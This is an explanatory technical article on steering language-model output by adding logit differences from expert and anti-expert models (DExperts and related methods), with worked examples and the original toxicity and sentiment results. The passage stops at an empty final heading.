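# Combining language model logits with positive and negative experts, from DExperts decoding to training signals

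## How a language model scores the next token, and what it means to multiply models

Combining logits with positive and negative experts is a way to steer what a language model writes without changing the model itself. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple version. Before a large model picks its next word, the method adds to its scores the difference between the scores of two other models, often smaller ones: an expert trained on text with a wanted trait and an anti-expert trained on text with the opposite trait. The name is short for "decoding-time experts", and decoding is the stage at which a trained model produces text. Researchers later used the same sum to transfer the effects of training from a small model to a large one, and by 2026 they were also using it to make training targets and rewards. These methods all rely on the fact that adding models' scores multiplies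 their probabilities.

### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early steering work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Gemma 3 about 262,000. Different tokenizers also cut the same text into different numbers of tokens (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). These differences matter when combining models, because two models with different vocabularies score different lists of tokens, so their scores can't be added token by token.

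Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and it can be positive or negative and of any size. A function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. In the notation of Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, with logits z₁ to z_K for a vocabulary of K tokens, the probability of token i is

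p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The program that runs the model then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where each token's probability is computed from the text before it.

If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 1, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so their probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Adding the same number to both logits, such as 5, doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which the division cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models use tools, gives a short proof of the converse, that two lists of logits with the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every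 logit.

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. In the example the log-probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313, which are the original logits with 2.313 taken off each. Log-probabilities are therefore logits with one particular choice of constant, and Mattei and Loureiro show that they can replace the logits without any loss. Multiplying the logits by a number, on the other hand, does have an effect. Doubling them to 4 and 2 moves the probabilities to 0.881 and 0.119, the same result as squaring the old probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. (The familiar "temperature" setting of a chatbot is the inverse of this multiplier.)

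Some models squash their logits before the softmax, replacing z with s·tanh(z/s) so that no score can exceed s. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every logit before squashing changes the gaps between tokens' scores, and therefore the predictions. For these models, the scores to combine are the squashed ones.

### Adding logits, multiplying probabilities

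Suppose two models share a vocabulary and someone adds their logits token by token. Each logit is a log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The sum is then log p_A(i) + log p_B(i) plus some constant, and the softmax discards the constant. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, what remains is

p(i) = p_A(i) · p_B(i) / Σⱼ p_A(j) · p_B(j)

Adding two models' logits amounts to multiplying their probabilities for each token, then renormalising, which means dividing by the total so that the results sum to 1. Subtracting a model's logits divides by its probabilities. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) writes out the derivation for a combination that includes both addition and subtraction.

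The idea of combining models by multiplication is older than modern language models. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, called the result a product of experts and contrasted it with a mixture, which takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities. For sentences, Hinton imagined one expert that ensures the tenses agree and another that ensures the subject and verb agree in number. Neither needs to model anything else. Sentences that satisfy one expert but violate the other are, in the words of Hinton's 2000 technical report, "ruled out by their low probability under the other expert models".

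An example with two models shows the contrast. Suppose the only possible tokens after "The soup was" are "delicious" and "awful".

| | "delicious" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average of A and B | 0.695 | 0.305 |
| Product, before renormalising | 0.396 | 0.006 |
| Product, renormalised | 0.985 | 0.015 |

Model A gives "awful" the highest probability. Averaging the two models leaves the word with a probability of almost a third despite model B's low probability for it, while multiplying them reduces it to nearly zero. If model B's probability were exactly zero, the product would be zero whatever model A's probability was, but the average would still be 0.30. A product therefore lets one model veto a token. A softmax never returns an exact zero, though, so the veto is only partial with real models. If model A had given "awful" a probability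 of 0.999, the word's probability in the product would have been 0.91 despite model B.

Multiplying models also sharpens the distribution. If two models each give one of two tokens a probability of 0.8, their average is 0.8, but their product is 0.94 after renormalizing. Hinton valued this in high-dimensional problems, where an average can never be sharper than the individual models. Sharpening helps only if the models are right. If both give the correct answer 0.4 and the same wrong answer 0.6, the product lowers the correct answer to 0.31.

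*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of combining language models. It combines pairs of prompts within one model, and pairs of different models, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). The tasks included school mathematics, database queries and word sorting. The expected accuracy of an average is the weighted mean of its members' accuracies, so it cannot beat the best member. Combinations that favor outputs their members agree on, such as the product, consistently did better than averaging the models' token probabilities. Combining generally improved on the best single member, except on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

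Chan and colleagues, however, multiplied the probabilities of whole texts, as Hinton had also specified for sequences, whereas DExperts and its relatives multiply and renormalise at every token. To measure the difference, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for endings that suit both. Multiplying token by token put relatively too much probability on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next token after either prompt and so gets a high product before it is clear whether any good ending follows. The researchers also scored the same endings under a single prompt that asked for a favourite "physicist and author". Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text products and 0.090 with the token-by-token products. This was one small test on an old model with 200 endings, but it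 is a reason not to assume that summing logits selects the texts with the highest combined probability under all the models.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The experts in such a product are usually ordinary language models at different stages of training. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts and adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Liu and colleagues, for example, needed only about three minutes on one graphics processor to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 on roughly 650 online comments.

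Reinforcement learning after pretraining uses scores instead of example texts. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence after pretraining as fine-tuning on instructions, then training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

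Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives them 0.5 each, the divergence from P to Q is 0.37. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives 0.51.

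This asymmetry separates products of models from averages. Chan and colleagues show that both minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences between the combined distribution and the member models, but with the arguments in a different order. When the combined distribution comes first, in the place of P, the result is a weighted product, where each member's probability is raised to the power of its weight. When the members come first, it is a weighted average. In the product's case, the penalty is large if the combined distribution puts probability where a member has almost none, which is why a single member can veto a token.

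KL divergence is also used in reinforcement learning. A model trained only to maximize a reward may learn to exploit the reward's mistakes, so trainers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy saved before this stage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common estimate of the penalty at each token, which is the trained model's log-probability for the token minus the reference model's, with the difference multiplied by a constant. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, that difference is 0.59. DAPO drops the penalty because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point.

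### Steering without retraining

By 2021 large language models wrote fluent text, but much of their abuse and bias came from training data collected from the web. Fine-tuning was the obvious remedy, but models were becoming too large for most researchers to retrain. Liu and colleagues cited models with 175 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Outsiders could not retrain some models at all. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-3 only as a paid service that returned the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step. A model could instead be trained from the start to obey labels for topic or style, as the 1.6-billion-parameter model CTRL was with more than 50 of them, but the labels had to be fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues also objected that such training can steer toward a trait but not away from one. This objection is fair to fine-tuning on good examples, but less so to reinforcement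 learning, where a reward can be negative. They wanted a method that worked on the finished model's output, and two earlier methods had already left the large model's weights unchanged.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steers a language model with a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to have some trait. The classifier can be as simple as a list of topic words or a single layer with about a thousand weights. At each token, PPLM computes the classifier's gradient to find which way to shift the language model's stored activations for the preceding text so that the trait becomes more likely. It shifts the activations that way, usually three to ten times, before computing the next token's probabilities. Shifting them too far produces nonsense, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the unmodified model and samples from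 a weighted product of the modified and unmodified distributions. The repeated gradient steps are slow. Liu and colleagues measured 25.39 seconds for a continuation of at most 20 tokens, against 0.094 seconds for GPT-2 alone. PPLM also needs access to a model's internals, which GPT-3's users did not have.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaced the classifier with a small language model whose predictions depend on a label, such as "positive" or "negative", at the start of the text. GeDi runs this model twice on the text so far, once with the wanted label and once with the unwanted one. It then uses Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, to turn the two predictions into the probability that a text continuing with a given token belongs to the wanted class. If nothing yet favours either class, a token with probability 0.03 under the wanted label and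 0.01 under the unwanted one scores 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. GeDi raises this score to a chosen power and multiplies the large model's probability for the token by the result.

Two runs of the small model score every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier of the same type would need a separate run for each token. Liu and colleagues timed GeDi at 0.276 seconds per continuation, roughly ninety times faster than PPLM. Comparing the labels also cancels out vocabulary they share. Krause and colleagues trained one such model on film reviews, and when it wrote by itself it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. But a word like "cinematic" is about equally likely in good and bad reviews, so its score stays near 0.5, and the large model is influenced mostly by the difference in tone. DExperts relies on the same cancellation, but it skips the class probability and adds the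 difference between the logits of its positive and negative experts directly to the large model's logits.

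## The DExperts formula, step by step

DExperts runs three language models at once: a large base model and the two models that steer it, an expert and an anti-expert. To make the base model less toxic, for example, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the expert on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic.

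### One decoding step

Each step starts from a prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. It then runs as follows:

1. All three models read the prefix, and each computes a logit for every token in their shared vocabulary. Call these lists z for the base model, z⁺ for the expert and z⁻ for the anti-expert.
2. For each token, the program subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a number α, and adds the result to the base model's logit.
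3. The program applies the softmax to these sums, draws the next token and adds it to the prefix that all three models read at the next step.

In one line, the program draws the next token from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The expert and anti-expert only score possible continuations of the text that the combined model is generating, so their scores depend on the context. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic anti-expert gives "her" a higher score than "his", so subtracting its logits makes "her" less likely. A list of banned words would not catch this, because "her" is harmless in most sentences.

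### From a sum of logits to a ratio of probabilities

As before, each logit is a log-probability plus a constant. Writing P, P⁺ and P⁻ for the three models' probabilities and c, c⁺ and c⁻ for the constants, the sum becomes

z(i) + α(z⁺(i) − z⁻(i)) = log P(i) + α·log(P⁺(i)/P⁻(i)) + [c + α(c⁺ − c⁻)]

The softmax discards the bracket, which is the same for every token, and the new probability is

P̃(i) = P(i)·(P⁺(i)/P⁻(i))^α / Σⱼ P(j)·(P⁺(j)/P⁻(j))^α

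DExperts multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, then renormalises. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) uses the same construction, and the constants cancel in the same way.

Merchant and Levy distinguish three cases. If the expert and anti-expert give a token similar probabilities, the ratio is close to 1 and has almost no effect. A ratio well above 1 raises the token's probability, and a ratio well below 1 lowers it. Only the ratio matters, so probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 have the same effect as 0.6 and 0.3. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses the formula to build a training target, describes the pair as dividing out whatever the two models agree on. Small models can therefore steer a large one even though they may be wrong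 about many things, because a mistake that the expert and anti-expert share to the same degree cancels.

The ratio is also easier to interpret than the difference between logits, because a positive difference does not show that the expert gives a token a higher probability than the anti-expert does. If the differences for two tokens are 5 and 4, both are positive, but the second token becomes less likely relative to the first.

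### A worked example, and what α does

Suppose the prefix is "The hotel staff were" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The expert was trained on positive reviews and the anti-expert on negative ones.

| | "friendly" | "rude" | "waiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Anti-expert | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of expert to anti-expert | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
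| α = 1, before renormalising | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| α = 1, renormalised | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| α = 2, before renormalising | 2.00 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| α = 2, renormalised | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The word "waiting" has a ratio of 1, yet its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.09. Renormalising lowers it, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and "friendly" has gained more than "rude" has lost. The odds between two tokens are a better guide to the effect of α. "Friendly" starts out 2.5 times as likely as "waiting", and each increase of 1 in α doubles those odds, to 5 and then 10.

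At α = 0 every ratio becomes 1, which leaves the base model unchanged. Liu and colleagues call α the strength of control over the base model, and they used 2.0 to reduce toxicity and 3.2 to control sentiment. At 3.2, a ratio of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 9. As α grows further, the token with the highest ratio takes nearly all the probability, even if the base model gave it very little.

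The effect of a given α depends on the expert and anti-expert pair. If another pair had ratios of 4, 0.16 and 1 for the three words, it would have the same effect at α = 1 as this pair has at α = 2. A pair with ratios further from 1 usually needs a smaller α for the same amount of steering.

A negative α swaps the roles of the expert and anti-expert. With α = −1, the example gives probabilities of 0.208, 0.625 and 0.167, so "rude" becomes the most likely word. Liu and colleagues used one pair of sentiment models in both directions, with α = 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative. Reversing the sign for a detoxifying pair would make text more toxic, and they acknowledge that someone could use the method to generate hateful text.

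### Several pairs at once

The formula extends to more than one trait by adding a difference for each:

softmax(z + α₁(z₁⁺ − z₁⁻) + α₂(z₂⁺ − z₂⁻) + …)

Each pair multiplies the base model's probability by its own ratio, raised to its own power. Liu and colleagues noted this possibility but did not test it. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, generalised the sum to any number of models with positive or negative weights, and list DExperts as one case. Its weights are 1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert, so they add up to 1 however many pairs are used. If all the models had identical probabilities, the formula would therefore return those probabilities, whereas multiplying the models' probabilities together would sharpen the distribution.

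Combining traits is difficult for two reasons. First, *ECO Decoding* (2025), a paper on steering dialogue, points out that the number of settings to search grows exponentially when each trait has its own fixed strength. With ten candidate values per trait, three traits have 1,000 possible settings. The paper is about classifiers, but the count is the same for pairs of experts. Second, traits can overlap, and *Palette of Language Models* (2025) criticizes simple sums for treating them as independent. If a politeness pair and a cheerfulness pair each give "lovely" a ratio of 3, the sum multiplies the word's weight by 9, even though both pairs may be responding to much the same quality.

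### Rare tokens, and why DExperts cuts the list first

We can add a fourth token, "mesmerizing", to the hotel example. It is an odd description of hotel staff, and the base model gives it a probability of only 0.001. The expert was trained on enthusiastic reviews and gives it 0.01, while the anti-expert gives it 0.0001, so the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is 100. The other tokens' probabilities shrink very slightly so that each model's probabilities still sum to 1.

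At α = 1 the new token's weight is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which gives it about 7% of the total probability. At α = 2 its weight is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, while the other three tokens together weigh about 2.2, so its probability rises to 82%. At α = 3.2 its probability is more than 99%, even though it is only 0.1% under the base model and 1% under the expert.

Ratios are most likely to be extreme where the probabilities are tiny. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than one percentage point, but their ratio is 100, and both models may have seen too few relevant examples to estimate such small numbers well. With tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary, a few are likely to have very large ratios by chance.

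*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compared a large model with a small one and looked for tokens with the highest log ratio. In a passage where "1961" was a correct continuation, the highest ratio belonged to "NetMessage", a nonsensical choice. Its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, a ratio of about 37,500. Including the base model in the formula would not be enough to stop such a token. If the large model served as both base and expert, then at α = 2 "NetMessage" would have a weight of about 4.2, while a token that all the models were certain of would have a weight of only 1.

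DExperts deals with this by removing unlikely tokens from the base model's list before adding the difference between the expert and anti-expert logits. Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, in their case 0.9. They set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those tokens keep zero probability whatever finite difference is added. DExperts then adds the difference to the remaining tokens' logits and samples from the result without truncating it again.

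In the hotel example, the base model's two most likely words add up to just under 0.8, so the set must also include "waiting" to reach 0.9. "Mesmerizing" drops out, and at α = 2 the probabilities of the other three words return to 0.89, 0.02 and 0.09. The order of operations matters because combining the models before making the cut would keep "mesmerizing" and "friendly" and remove the two words to which the base model gave far higher probabilities than "mesmerizing".

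The cut also protects easy choices. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their tokenizer splits into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", the large and small models both gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99. With a nucleus of 0.9, "orn" is the only token left, so the expert and anti-expert can't change the choice. Without the cut, another token with a base probability of 0.001 and an expert-to-anti-expert probability ratio of 100 would get about 91% of the final probability at α = 2.

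This protection is weaker when the base model spreads its probability over hundreds of plausible words, because the nucleus then contains many tokens with probabilities near 0.001, and any of them may have a large ratio. A cut by rank is weaker when the base model is confident, because its fiftieth choice may have almost no probability but still make the top 100, the list that GPT-3's interface supplied. Either cut also prevents the expert from introducing a good word that the base model has left out, so if every remaining token leads to undesirable text, DExperts can only choose among them.

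### Probabilities in place of logits

Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, print a similar-looking formula under the name of proxy-tuning, a later method that uses the DExperts sum to transfer the effects of fine-tuning:

P(i) + (P⁺(i) − P⁻(i))

The formula has no α, and it adds and subtracts probabilities, whereas proxy-tuning adds and subtracts logits. For the original three words, it gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.0 and 0.2, while the logit version gives 0.76, 0.09 and 0.15. The first word's probability is similar, but "rude" can no longer be chosen. Multiplying the difference by 2 would give 1.1, −0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 1, but the first two are not valid probabilities.

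The two rules also differ in how they use the base model's probabilities. Adding probabilities gives a token the same bonus regardless of its probability under the base model. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.000001 under the base model, 0.30 under the expert and 0.01 under the anti-expert. Adding probabilities raises it to about 0.29. The logit rule at α = 1 multiplies it by 30, to 0.00003 before renormalising, so a very low base probability can still keep the token very unlikely.

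For a token that is rare under all three models, adding probabilities is the safer rule. With a strength of 2, it raises the probability of "mesmerizing" from 0.001 to only about 0.02, while adding logits raises it to 0.82. Subtracting 0.0001 from 0.01 gives almost the same result as subtracting 0.50 from 0.51, but the ratio is 100 for the first pair and only 1.02 for the second.

Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, chose probabilities over logits because they had worked better in initial experiments. Their rule has no separate expert and uses P + α(P − P⁻), where P⁻ comes from a model trained on toxic comments. They apply a nucleus cut first, clip the results to between 0 and 1, and then renormalise. Since P⁻ cannot be negative, the rule can multiply a token's weight by at most 1 + α before renormalising. This limit, which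 the corresponding rule for logits lacks, may help explain why Niu and colleagues could use a strength of 5 and keep the text fluent.

### Steering with an anti-expert alone

Sometimes there are examples of unwanted text but no matching collection of good text. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version of DExperts that uses the base model as its own expert. Replacing z⁺ with z gives

z + α(z − z⁻) = (1 + α)z − αz⁻

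Each token's weight is P(i)·(P(i)/P⁻(i))^α. With α = 2, the three hotel words get probabilities of 0.82, 0.06 and 0.12 after normalization. This still shifts them in the right direction, but less than using the expert does.

An anti-expert trained on toxic comments learns the general features of online comments as well as toxicity. A non-toxic expert trained on comments from the same source learns the same general features, so they cancel in the ratio. The larger loss from using the base model in place of the expert is that these features no longer cancel. The base model learned from much more varied text, so comparing it with the anti-expert measures the difference between general web text and online comments as well as the difference between ordinary and toxic language.

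Suppose "article" has a probability of 0.02 under the base model but 0.06 under both the expert and the anti-expert, because people who comment on news sites often mention the article. With the full pair, its ratio is 1 and its weight stays the same. With the anti-expert alone, the ratio is 1/3, and at α = 2 the formula divides this harmless word's weight by 9. The reverse error can be worse. A word that is common on the web but rare in comments might have a probability of 0.02 under the base model and 0.0005 under both of the others. The full pair still doesn't change its weight, but without the expert its ratio is 40, and at α = 2 its weight grows 1,600-fold. The nucleus cut doesn't prevent this if the word is among the base model's likely choices.

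Liu and colleagues did not expect an expert trained on comments to be free of social bias, but they trained one so that it would model the same kind of text as the anti-expert and provide a better contrast. In their tests, the version without an expert still reduced toxicity, but its output was less fluent and less diverse. It did much worse at steering negative prompts toward positive endings. Without an expert, the formula only steers away from negative text, so neutral or irrelevant text can satisfy it as well as positive text can.

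Dekoninck and colleagues limit the damage by lowering only the tokens to which the unwanted model assigns a higher probability than the base model does. All other tokens keep their original weights, so a word that is rare in toxic text gets no boost. They compared this rule with plain subtraction of 0.6 times the unwanted model. Dividing by the total weight of 0.4 turns that subtraction into the anti-expert formula at α = 1.5. Their selective rule used a weight of 0.96, equivalent to α = 24 for the tokens it affects. On three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the selective rule produced text with a higher probability under the unsteered model, a common measure of fluency, at similar or slightly lower toxicity. This suggests that much of the harm from plain subtraction comes from the tokens it raises.

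Another remedy is to make the anti-expert more like the base model. Niu and colleagues built theirs by training a short artificial prompt for the base model without changing its weights. When they tested pairs of models across different sizes, toxicity fell most when both models had the same weights. Sharing weights removes differences that come from model size, but an anti-expert trained only on toxic comments still learns the habits of comment writers.

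Adding an expert does not guarantee that unwanted differences cancel, either. Merchant and Levy used a pair of small models to remove knowledge of particular years from a large model that was recommending shares. The large model might begin a list item with a company's name where a small model would begin with a ticker symbol. If only one of the small models used the large model's format, the difference in their logits reflected formatting as well as knowledge. To reduce this problem, Merchant and Levy trained both small models on questions and answers generated by the large model.

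## What the DExperts experiments found

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested whether DExperts could keep a language model from writing toxic text and whether it could make the model's text positive or negative in sentiment. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, as the base model for both tasks.

### Reducing toxicity

Liu and colleagues trained the toxicity experts on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes, using about 1.4 million non-toxic comments for the expert and 160,000 toxic ones for the anti-expert. They set α to 2.0 after comparing toxicity and fluency at several values.

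The toxicity test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from web pages. Each method generated 25 continuations per prompt, each at most 20 tokens long. Perspective, Jigsaw's online service, gave every continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The main measure was the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic.

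Liu and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, computed with a larger GPT-2 model. A perplexity of 25 means that each token was about as hard for the larger model to predict as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Average highest toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 |
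| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert by itself | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.61 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 |

With large experts, DExperts cut the chance of a toxic continuation by three quarters but raised perplexity from about 25 to 32. GeDi reduced toxicity less and had almost twice the perplexity of DExperts. The small experts, with 124 million parameters each, reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones but made the text less fluent.

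The non-toxic expert on its own was not much less toxic than GPT-2, so DExperts does not work simply by making the base model more like the expert. Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from subtracting the anti-expert. Adding the expert lowered toxicity further, from 0.191 to 0.128, and reduced perplexity from 52 to 32, as one would expect if the expert cancels the style of comment writers.

The figures 0.520 and 0.128 are the chances that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, they would correspond to about 3% and 0.5% of single continuations. Liu and colleagues also paid people to compare single continuations for 120 prompts, with three raters per comparison. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. They also judged it less toxic more often than PPLM, GeDi and the model with further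 training. The gap from GPT-2 is smaller than the automatic scores might suggest, partly because most single continuations are harmless with or without steering.

Liu and colleagues tested how much data the experts need, since someone with their own definition of harmful language may not have 160,000 examples of it. They trained pairs of experts on five amounts of text, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens, and tested them on 1,000 prompts. The smallest amount, about 650 comments, was less than 0.4% of the full toxic set, but it reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Larger amounts reduced it further.

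Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's paid API, where DExperts could reweight only the top 100 tokens. The large GPT-2 experts still lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 0.515 to 0.111. This shows that the experts need not be built from the model they steer, and that DExperts can work without access to a model's weights. However, Ada was the smallest GPT-3 model available, so the test does not show that the same experts could steer the 175-billion-parameter version. The paper reports no fluency figures for Ada.

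### Controlling sentiment

For the second task, Liu and colleagues trained one expert on 4,963 positive film reviews and another on 4,650 negative ones. They collected short sentence openings from web text, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and used a classifier to label the continuations. Openings with 12 or 13 positive continuations became the neutral prompts, those with 25 negative continuations became the negative prompts, and those with at least 24 positive continuations became the positive prompts. Steering a negative prompt toward a positive ending is the harder test, because the base model almost always continues it negatively.

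This table gives the share of continuations that the classifier labelled positive when each method steered toward positive text.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.02% | 0.00% | 29.28 |
| Further training on positive web text | 77.24% | 14.17% | 30.52 |
| GeDi | 86.01% | 26.80% | 58.41 |
| Positive expert by itself | 79.83% | 43.80% | 64.32 |
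| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.72% | 4.43% | 46.00 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.46% | 36.42% | 45.83 |

At α = 3.2, DExperts made nearly all continuations of neutral prompts positive, but only about a third of continuations of negative prompts. The version with only the anti-expert almost completely failed to make continuations of negative prompts positive. Liu and colleagues ran that version at a lower strength of 2.0, which may explain part of the gap.

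Used alone, the positive expert did best on negative prompts, but it did so by turning them into film reviews. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt was "Trust in automation can only evolve from", and the positive expert continued it with text about a story and its fresh premise. In DExperts, the two experts' shared film vocabulary mostly cancels, and the continuation was about experience, research and their benefits for businesses.

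Steering toward negative text worked better than steering toward positive text. At α = −3.2, 64% of the continuations of positive prompts were negative, while in the opposite test 36% of the continuations of negative prompts were positive. Liu and colleagues suspected that it is easier to turn a positive prompt negative than the reverse. Human raters judged the DExperts text more negative in 62% to 78% of comparisons with GPT-2, PPLM, CTRL and the further-trained model. GeDi came close on sentiment, but the raters found its text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

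These ratings matter because the automatic test was not fully independent. The sentiment classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts, so it may have labeled text as positive because it contained words typical of positive reviews, even where a reader would not find it positive.

Liu and colleagues also varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. Stronger steering changed the sentiment more but made the text less fluent, and this tradeoff was gradual. They settled on 3.2 because above it, sentiment changed less for each further loss of fluency. They acknowledged that reversing the sign of α can also steer the model toward harmful output.

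Liu and colleagues had less success in a small trial of rewriting sentences. The base model was BART, which reads a whole sentence and produces a new version of it. When they steered it toward positive text, a review that praised the food and complained about rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which left out the praise for the food as well as the complaint. The experts received only the new sentence so far as input, not the original, so they could not favor words that kept the original's meaning.

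### How far to trust the toxicity scores

All the automatic toxicity scores in the 2021 study came from Perspective. Liu and colleagues warned that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or is written by members of racial minorities, which was one reason they also used human raters. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and describes errors in both directions. An early version gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, while hateful statements that depend on background knowledge often went undetected. A steered model could therefore improve its score partly by not mentioning certain groups. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether DExperts did this.

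Jigsaw released the comments used to train the experts and also built Perspective, which scored the outputs for toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity datasets often use the same labelling scheme as Perspective's own training data. The experts may therefore have learned a definition of toxicity close to Perspective's, which would favor DExperts over methods trained on other material.

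Perspective's scores also changed over time, often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. A newer method could therefore look better than DExperts merely because its outputs were scored with a later version of Perspective.

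Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, reran DExperts and rescored the older methods' published text with the same version of Perspective. The chance of a toxic continuation was 0.25 for GPT-2, 0.06 for GeDi and 0.02 for DExperts. These figures were less than half the earlier ones, but the order was unchanged, so DExperts' lead over GeDi does not depend on the 2021 version of Perspective. Such checks will soon be impossible because Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

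The fluency tests were also narrow. The generated text was only twenty tokens long, about one sentence, so the tests couldn't show whether a steered model stays coherent over several paragraphs. Perplexity on a model's own output also doesn't measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) measured that and found much higher perplexity for DExperts than for its own method, which adjusts a small set of the base model's parameters during generation.

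### Later comparisons and retests

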